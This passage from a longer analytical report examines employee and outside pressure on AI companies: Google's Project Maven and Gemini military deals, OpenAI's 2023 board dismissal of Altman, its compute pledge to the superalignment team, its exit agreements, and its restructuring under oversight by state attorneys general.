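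About a dozen employees resigned, including Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland who said her work would have made later stages of Maven possible. More than 700 academics wrote to Google asking it to end the contract.

### What Google gave up in 2018

On 1 June 2018 Greene told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018).

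Pichai published a set of AI principles the following week. Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, for other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

The staff got less than they asked for, since Google completed the contract and promised less than a ban on all warfare technology. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Pichai also didn't specify how anyone would hold Google to the principles. Still, Google had written a new rule and given up a contract it wanted, which are the third and fifth steps on the scale of outcomes. In October it also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI. If the Maven protests contributed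 to that decision, they may have cost Google far more than the Maven contract, although a competitor might have won JEDI anyway.

Pichai later played down the protest, saying, "We don't run the company by referendum." He said he had listened to people who actually worked on building AI, so even by his own account, employees influenced him. The leaked emails are better evidence of that influence, because executives wrote them before the protest began. In September 2017 the executives wanted the work to grow. They abandoned it nine months later, and the backlash is the obvious explanation.

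The staff's influence is harder to separate from that of the press. The senior engineers' private complaints had not stopped the project, and Google reversed itself only after the story became public. Executives had feared bad publicity from the start. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, had warned colleagues that the deal would be "red meat to the media". Neither the staff nor the reporters would probably have changed the decision alone, so this was a hybrid strategy, even if nobody planned it.

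After employees stopped Google from building the drone software for Maven, the Pentagon found another company to take over Google's part of the project. In an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), a senior Google executive told staff that the new contractor would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers, and that Google's ethics reviewers had approved this.

### Belfield's explanation

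Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) that this kind of activism had worked mainly because AI experts shared a culture and companies badly needed them.

The first reason is that AI researchers formed an epistemic community, a network of experts who agree on how their subject works and on what policies they want. They went to the same few conferences and signed the same open letters. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed a 2015 letter about weapons that choose and kill targets on their own. Google's organisers could therefore appeal to opinions that many of their colleagues already held.

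The second reason is what Belfield calls bargaining power. AI specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and employers struggled to replace them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2019 that individual researchers had a lot of power because there weren't enough of them. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

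Belfield also suggested treating employees as a "veto player", meaning someone who must agree before a change can happen. Google's managers and the Pentagon had apparently thought that only the two of them needed to agree.

He expected most of these advantages to continue, but was unsure whether AI specialists would remain scarce or keep their shared culture. Universities were training more of them, although demand might grow just as quickly, and newcomers who had not spent years at the same small conferences might be less united. Employers already had some advantages, since few technology workers belonged to unions and many had signed confidentiality agreements. His theory implies that staff should lose influence as they become easier to replace or less united.

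### Dismissals and a deleted promise

In 2020 Google employees asked Pichai to stop selling technology to the police, and the company refused. A larger dispute concerned Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. In April 2024 employees staged sit-ins lasting nearly ten hours at Google offices in New York and California. Google fired 28 people (Alba and Love, 2024) and about 20 more the following week.

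Axios' *Google fires more employees over protest of cloud contract with Israel* (2024) reports that the group representing the workers accused Google of silencing dissent. Google said that everyone it fired had personally disrupted its offices, and that Nimbus did not involve military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Pichai told staff in a memo that "this is a business" and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

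The Nimbus protesters had occupied offices, so their dismissal doesn't prove that Google would have fired people for signing a letter. It probably made other employees more nervous about protesting, though. The Nimbus contract was also worth far more than Google's initial share of Maven, so Google would have lost more money by dropping it.

In February 2025 Google replaced its AI principles and removed the promises about weapons and surveillance, which had lasted more than six and a half years. In Google's *Responsible AI*, Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI. They said Google would still follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and would assess whether the benefits of its work substantially outweighed the risks. Their post did not mention the deleted promises.

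### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic's contract prohibited domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused to remove those limits. The government then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. In late April the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models while the case continued, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

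American agencies could carry out what amounts to mass surveillance of Americans while keeping to "lawful" uses of AI. The journalist Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, cites legal experts who say that the agencies may buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI.

Google and OpenAI employees supported Anthropic in the open letter *We Will Not Be Divided*. They asked their leaders to refuse the Pentagon permission to use the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, the letter had more than 200 signatures by late February, and its organisers said they had no ties to any AI company. By 10 March it had nearly 900 signatures (Fortune, 2026). More than 100 Google AI employees made a similar request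 in a separate letter to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist.

The open letter argued that the Pentagon was making each company afraid that the other would give in. A company that refused alone would lose business to its rival, but the Pentagon would find it much harder to replace both. Employees hoped that showing where staff at each company stood would help the companies refuse together. But they could not commit their executives, and Elon Musk's xAI could still accept the Pentagon's terms, as it later did.

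### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February, after saying publicly that it supported Anthropic's limits. Employees criticised the deal, and some ChatGPT users switched to Claude, which became the most popular app in Apple's store. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left over the controversy.

On 2 March OpenAI added new terms. According to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), under these terms the Pentagon will not use OpenAI's tools for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data it has bought. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Altman later apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic".

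Staff pressure probably contributed to this change. The change came within days, and according to The Decoder, Altman's post about the new terms was originally a message to employees. But OpenAI was also losing customers and facing criticism in the press, so it might have changed the contract even without pressure from employees. The new terms are also open to dispute, because they prohibit only "intentional" surveillance and OpenAI published only part of the contract.

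Google's employees had less success when more than 560 of them published a letter on 27 April asking Pichai to refuse classified military work. That day, Google expanded an existing Pentagon contract to allow the use of its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm*. The original contract was worth about $200 million.

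The agreement says that the Pentagon "should not" use Gemini for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording does not create an enforceable obligation for the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, said Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful use. He thought the published parts of OpenAI's contract offered more protection. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, called the deal "shameful" after spending two months trying to prevent it.

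By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, but Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. There is no sign that employees changed any term of the agreement. They may have had some influence elsewhere. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms.

### Why the 2018 victory did not last

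| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified use of Gemini, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported value | $15 million to Google over 18 months, with hopes of $250 million a year | Expansion of a contract worth about $200 million |
| Staff signatures | Nearly 5,000 | About 1,000 by early May |
| Rough share of workforce | 5% | 0.5% |
| Technology | Image recognition adapted for drones | A general-purpose model |
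| Competitors | Several had wanted the work | OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms |
| Result | Google did not renew the contract | Google kept the agreement |

Laura Nolan thinks that layoffs have weakened technology workers and that companies now hope AI can replace some engineers. This fits Belfield's theory, but leading AI researchers were still hard to replace in 2026. Those at Google could also threaten to join Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's demands. There was little sign that they used this bargaining power. In 2018 some employees resigned or refused to interview candidates, but in early May 2026 the letter was the only organised opposition at Google.

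Employees may have cared just as much even though fewer of them signed. Google never clearly told staff about the negotiations, and a DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that many still hadn't heard of the deal. According to Laura Nolan, Google responded to the Maven protest by closing many internal mailing lists and the internal social network. Employees had first learned of Maven on that network, so the closures made it harder for them to find out about a contract and organise against it.

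The technology had changed too. Google engineers had to keep adapting the Maven software for the Air Force, so they could obstruct the project by refusing to work on it. Gemini is a general-purpose model, so researchers who improve it for ordinary customers also improve it for the Pentagon. They can avoid helping the military only by refusing to work on Gemini at all. Staff also can't see what the military does with the model on a classified network. These changes probably weakened employees' power to block military work more than the layoffs did.

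Competition alone doesn't explain the different results, because Amazon had also wanted the Maven contract and another company took over the work when Google left. But Google's executives could not say in 2018 that everyone else had already agreed, while by April 2026 they could point to OpenAI and xAI. Managers could now use this argument against their employees, whereas in Briscoe and Safford's study of partner benefits, employees cited other companies' decisions to persuade their managers.

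Donald Trump was president in both 2018 and 2026, so a change of party can't explain the difference either, but the government had become much more willing to punish a company that refused. Google lost a contract and the chance of more military business by leaving Maven. Anthropic's experience suggested that if Google refused in 2026, it could also lose customers who did business with the military. In the simple model of when companies concede, the cost of giving in to staff had risen sharply. The threat of punishment can't be the whole explanation, because Google had deleted its promise about weapons a year before the government punished Anthropic.

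Google could delete that promise because the company had made it alone. Employees had no vote on the principles, and the 2018 text already mentioned a "willingness to adapt our approach". Keeping the old wording might not have prevented the 2026 agreement, because executives could have argued that injuring people was not Gemini's "principal purpose". A promise never to build warfare technology, which employees had originally demanded, would have been harder to get around. Anthropic had put its limits into a contract, so the Pentagon could not remove them without the company's consent. Anthropic still needed executives who were willing to lose the business.

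## OpenAI, 2023 and 2024: a board dismissal, a promise of computing power and exit agreements

Unlike Google's employees, who could only ask their chief executive to change course, OpenAI's board could dismiss its own, and it fired Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned four days later, and three of the four directors who had voted against him soon left the board. Earlier that year, OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team, which reportedly got far less. The one clear success for safety advocates in this period came in May 2024, after a former employee refused to sign his exit agreement.

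### The dismissal and the staff letter

By 2023 OpenAI did most of its work through a company that could pay investors a limited profit. A nonprofit controlled that company, and the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission. Microsoft invested $10 billion that year but had no vote on the board. Altman had cited the board's power as a reason to trust OpenAI, telling Bloomberg in 2023, "The board can fire me. I think that's important."

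Much of what is known about the dismissal comes from sworn testimony in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and accused Altman of abandoning its charitable mission. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether the accusations were true. Several witnesses had interests of their own. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, both run competing companies, and Sutskever also holds about $7 billion of OpenAI's shares.

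Sutskever, a board member, had wanted Altman gone for at least a year but waited until most directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* describes the 52-page memo he wrote at the board's request, in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Most of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a form that would delete itself, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he heard about them.

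On 17 November the board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid" with it and gave no further explanation. There was never much doubt that the board had the legal power to dismiss him. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said a nonprofit board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's next board, found that the directors had "broad discretion" to fire Altman, although it thought his conduct did not require it (Fortune (2024)).

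The staff could put pressure on the board by threatening to leave. Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had quit over Altman's dismissal. Nearly all of OpenAI's 800 or so employees then signed a letter calling for the board to resign and Altman to return, according to Good Morning America, and they threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Because jobs were waiting there, they could leave at little risk to themselves. If they had left, the directors would have kept legal control of OpenAI but lost almost all its staff.

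The remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but practical obstacles ended the talks almost immediately. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman. Sutskever recalled that Helen Toner, one of the independent directors, replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. He disagreed and signed the letter supporting Altman's return.

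The board had not told staff what its complaints were, so the signatures do not show that staff had weighed those complaints and rejected them. Employees got most of their expected pay in shares, which gave them a strong reason to keep the company together. Some had other reasons. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

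Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called the directors' handling of the dismissal "amateur city" and said he never got clarity about their reasons. Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake, but Sutskever made similar criticisms. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that he faulted his fellow directors for rushing, being inexperienced and accepting poor legal advice. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

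Toner and Tasha McCauley, another independent director, left the board, as did Sutskever. They had been the directors most inclined to check Altman, and they lost their seats after using their strongest power, which was to dismiss him. Nadella acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible new directors and vetoed at least two, though he described this as giving suggestions. According to Piedmont Exedra, Campbell worried that the new members had less experience with safety than the old ones.

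### How far safety was a motive

OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's review in March 2024. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and found that the board's decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. *OpenAI #16*, Zvi's commentary on an investigation by The New Yorker, criticises the review as too narrow and points out that OpenAI never released a full report.

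The directors' testimony partly supports the firm's finding. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quote Toner as saying there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley also listed lies and resistance to oversight, along with complaints from senior staff. But she connected them to safety, because she doubted that the board was really overseeing the company at a time when the stakes were about to get much higher.

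Some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety procedures. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board (Futurism's *Under Oath*). TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the deployment of GPT-4 in India as another warning sign for the directors. The evidence that the new model skipped the review is limited, because Sutskever included the episode in his memo on Murati's word alone and later admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

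Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy. He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had given him little justification, according to Quartz (2026).

These accounts can be reconciled. The directors fired Altman because they thought they could not rely on what he told them, and a board that gets bad information cannot oversee safety or anything else. No witness said they fired him to stop a dangerous model. Safety was probably one reason his honesty mattered so much to them, but it was not the immediate cause of the firing. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether a board could block a particular release, because these directors never tried to.

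### The promise of 20%

In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", which looked like a very expensive commitment.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never got anything close to that share, citing half a dozen anonymous people who knew its work. They said the team received a much smaller share through the ordinary budget, which the company reset each quarter, and that leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Bob McGrew, a vice-president of research, passed on the refusals. By these accounts, Murati, who supplied much of the evidence against Altman, helped make those decisions.

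The wording of the promise made it hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years and nearly all the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, the team could have received almost nothing by May 2024 without OpenAI breaking its promise. The phrase "secured to date" also limited the promise to computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company later tripled its computing power, the promised 20% would be less than 7% of the new total.

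Falling short of 20% in the first year therefore does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The repeated refusals are better evidence, as is OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to disband the team and reassign its 25 or so members, with more than three years of the promise left. The promise had looked like a commitment of resources, the fourth step on the scale of outcomes, but it never got far beyond a statement.

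The failed dismissal seems to have worsened the team's problems with computing power. Sutskever did not return to work after Altman's reinstatement, and Kahn's sources said he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Five of them said the problems grew after November, while another said they had existed from the start. Both could be true, in which case the team was already struggling to get computing power when it lost its best advocate.

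Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind". He combined exit with voice by ending his posts with an appeal to the colleagues he was leaving, telling them he believed they could "ship" a change of culture (Goldman, 2024).

Sutskever's departure is harder to count as a protest. He wrote when he left that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI, and later said under oath that he had left because he had a big new idea that suited a new company. But at the trial he called the superalignment team's work the most important at OpenAI "for the long term".

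Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said OpenAI needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. This disagreement about research may explain some of the refusals, but it does not explain why OpenAI had promised so much to a team whose approach its leaders valued less.

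More safety researchers followed, and by August 2024 the co-founder John Schulman had also left (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI did not restore the team. In November 2023, nearly the whole staff had threatened to leave on the same day, before the board made its final decision. The safety researchers mostly left one at a time, after the company had already decided against them, so its leaders never had to consider losing all of them at once.

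### How the exit agreements worked

When Leike and Sutskever resigned, outsiders wondered why so few former employees would explain what was happening at OpenAI. One reason, Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, was that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned.

OpenAI was a private company and paid its staff partly in units, which work much like shares. Units "vest" over time, and employees normally treat vested units as theirs, just like salary already in the bank. They can turn them into money only when the company arranges a sale, known as a tender offer. The papers that OpenAI (2024) gave departing employees used those units as follows:

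1. An employee who resigned received a letter explaining that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units.
2. The release gave them nothing in return except the units they already had.
3. By signing, they promised not to make disparaging statements about OpenAI to anyone and to keep the terms secret for life. They could tell only a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family.
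4. If they broke these promises, OpenAI could take back the units and claim damages.

The release did allow former employees to give information to government agencies. But no American agency had the job of overseeing frontier AI, so the people most likely to act on a warning were journalists, legislators and the public.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022, quit in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign the exit agreement, though he expected to lose his units, which made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The secrecy clause bound only people who had signed, so he could confirm publicly that he had given up the money to avoid the agreement.

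### Five days in May

Piper's article appeared in Vox on 17 May 2024, the same day as Leike's posts. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so over a refusal to sign. Her sources said this was a change of policy. The next day Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. He said the company was already changing its exit paperwork.

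On 22 May Vox published a second article by Piper, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that handled employees' units, and the papers gave OpenAI wide powers to take the units back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter containing the 60-day demand. OpenAI had given at least two people seven days to sign. After one former employee hired a lawyer, OpenAI threatened to bar him from selling his units instead of threatening to cancel them.

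OpenAI went much further that day, saying it was removing the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers. It also said it was releasing former employees from their existing promises not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

OpenAI may already have been planning some of this. Kwon told staff that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, though the provision dated from 2019. But OpenAI released former employees only after Piper had published, and it made its second, larger concession when the documents came out. Her reporting probably determined when OpenAI acted, and the documents probably led it to concede more.

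Altman's claim not to have known remains in dispute. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, accused him in a court filing of lying to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices (Fortune (2025)). The reversal also left unsettled whether former employees could still sell their units on the same terms as everyone else. OpenAI said it expected that they could, but Piper pointed out that it had not committed to this.

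### Why OpenAI gave way on this demand

| | Dismissing Altman | Computing power | Exit agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | A new chief executive | 20% of existing computing power, over four years | Leave vested units alone and let former staff speak |
| Cost of conceding | Possibly most of the staff | A large share of a scarce resource | Very little money |
| What other staff could see | One sentence from the board | A vague pledge | Signed contracts and emails |
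| Who gained | Unclear to most employees | A team of about 25 | Everyone with units |
| Result | Reversed in four days | Team disbanded after ten months | Ban on criticism dropped in five days |

The two cases differ most in how much conceding would harm the company. OpenAI said it had never taken back any units, so it lost no income by promising not to. It gave up some control over what former employees could say, which might hurt it later. In the simple model of when companies concede, that harm was small, while the harm from keeping the clause was large and had already begun. Vox described a "firestorm" among the staff, and the company needed to recruit people who would accept units as pay. The reverse was true of computing power. Every chip for the safety team was one that a product team could not use, and refusing the team's requests did the company little harm until Leike complained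 in public.

Documents mattered because they made it hard for the company to deny or reinterpret what it had done. The board also had documents, but it did not show Sutskever's 52 pages to the employees whose support it needed. It had some reason for secrecy before it fired Altman, since he might have organised against the directors sooner. After the firing, secrecy mostly helped him. He and Brockman reportedly phoned employees to say there had been an "evil coup", and the directors gave no detailed account of their own.

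The staff's units had given them a reason to bring Altman back in November 2023, but six months later the same units gave them a reason to side with Kokotajlo against the exit agreements, whether or not they worried about AI. The safety issue he had raised was also about pay, so colleagues who disagreed with him about the risks could still be angry about it.

The demand was also easy to check. Former employees would either receive a release or not, whereas the superalignment team could not establish how much computing power it was owed. A clearly worded promise would have helped that team show that leaders were refusing it chips, but might not have got it the chips. Three cases are too few to separate these causes, but the most important seems to be how much OpenAI had to give up. It had to give up the least to fix the exit agreements, and fixing them allowed people to talk about whether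 the models were safe but did not make any model safer.

### The Right to Warn letter and California's law

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo was one of the 13. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes the group's accusation that OpenAI put profits and growth first and had used hardball tactics to keep workers quiet.

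The letter asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to punish employees who go public after other channels have failed. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet against any law.

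OpenAI's reversal had not solved this problem, because former employees could now criticize the company but still had to keep its secrets. They could say they distrusted its safety work, but might not be allowed to publish the internal test results that had led them to that view. The letter could not bind any company.

Legislation could protect whistleblowers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended clear protections for whistleblowers. Helen Toner, who had lost her seat on OpenAI's board, was one of the draft's reviewers. Newsom signed a new bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

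SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

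The exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter gave legislators a vivid example, but they were not the only cause of the whistleblower law, since SB 1047 had also included such protections. The law is more durable than OpenAI's new exit paperwork or Google's deleted promise about weapons because a company cannot repeal it.

However, SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who discovers a danger may not be covered. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate, but not public disclosures like Kokotajlo's. It also does not clearly protect conversations with private evaluators, which became part of the dispute when OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026.

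## OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control, 2024 and 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the company. The plan's critics could not stop it, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware could ask a court to block it. In May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control, and in October it completed a different restructuring on conditions the two attorneys general had negotiated.

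### A company with capped profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and raised $137 million in cash donations. By 2019, as OpenAI (2024) recounts in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, it expected to need about $10 billion. It therefore set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that capped what investors and employees could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. Any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit, and this could be an enormous sum if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

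Under the December 2024 plan, the company would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. It would issue ordinary shares and run OpenAI's whole business. The nonprofit would own some of the shares and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, worried that this would leave the company free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

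OpenAI said that investors wanted to back it but required "conventional equity" to invest at the scale it now needed. It later acknowledged to California's attorney general that the nonprofit's oversight had also put investors off. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, announced in March 2025 that it could cut a planned $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

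### Who opposed the plan

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in August 2024 and was trying to stop the restructuring. Meta urged California's attorney general to block the plan, according to The News International. Both had something to gain, since Meta and Musk's company xAI competed with OpenAI. *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Tong, April 2025) reported that the attorney general's office did not see how Musk's case served the public interest.

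Twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's case as non-parties. They could no longer threaten to resign, but they could tell the court what OpenAI had told them and that it had cited the nonprofit's control when recruiting staff.

On 9 April a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Some critics in California had no particular view on AI. Fred Blackwell, who runs the San Francisco Foundation, said he did not oppose every conversion of a nonprofit and wanted OpenAI to keep its promise to benefit humanity (KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*). Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Markup (2025) that a for-profit OpenAI should pay at least $30 billion for the nonprofit's control.

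The most detailed case against the plan came from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, helped to organise. More than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, signed its April letter to the two attorneys general (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). Other signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. The 25-page letter, quoted by Semafor, said of OpenAI that "building AGI is not its mission". It argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, so it was not enough to show that the plan would help the company raise money and build AGI faster.

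Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* also pointed out that Altman had told Congress in 2023 that the existing safeguards were important to OpenAI's mission. It warned the attorneys general that the plan would take away their power to protect the public. This was good issue selling because it tied the signers' worry about AI to something the attorneys general already had a duty to protect.

### What the attorneys general could do

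A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose. The state attorney general enforces this rule because members of the public usually can't sue a charity that breaks it. Two attorneys general had this authority over OpenAI, Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it operates.

Jennings represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta's authority comes from a California law on supervising charities, which also covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California. Either could have sued to stop the restructuring, and even a lawsuit that OpenAI won might have lasted beyond SoftBank's deadline. Slow permits similarly hurt Hoechst in Germany, whether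 or not the activists had a good case.

Both officials were already investigating when the letters arrived. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports about the plan, and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis. Bonta's inquiry seems to have started earlier, since he said in October 2025 that it had lasted a year and a half. The April campaign therefore cannot have caused either investigation, though it could have influenced what the investigators looked for.

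### From the reversal to the deal

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and cited its discussions with the two offices. Jennings's office says that OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Since the company's and the officials' accounts broadly agree, the attorneys general probably caused all or much of the reversal.

OpenAI may also have kept part of the old structure to protect itself from a hostile takeover by Musk. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit for this purpose. A nonprofit that chooses the company's directors makes such a takeover much harder, so this concession also suited OpenAI's management.

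After the announcement, Not For Private Gain (2025) told the attorneys general that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction" but that OpenAI had given too few details. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said that the charities' petition contained "serious misconceptions".

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation, a reorganisation of who owns what, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new public benefit corporation, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received 27%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), which left 47% for employees and other investors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the old structure and the original plan:

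| | Before | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit control | Over management | None | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
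| Attorneys general can oversee the company through the nonprofit | Yes | No | In part |

### The safety conditions

Neither attorney general formally approved the deal. They agreed not to object to it, provided OpenAI kept 20 commitments. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the most important ones for safety:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
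- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards and can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

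The nonprofit must also give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the company, a change to the company's mission or a cut in the nonprofit's special voting rights. He can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense. Senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter.

These promises are much harder to withdraw than Google's promise about weapons, which Google made on its own. OpenAI needs California's written consent to end the memorandum, and a San Francisco court decides any dispute. The promises are also clearer than OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its superalignment team, but the memorandum defines the committee's powers partly by referring to a September 2024 board document that OpenAI has not published.

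### A real concession, or control in name

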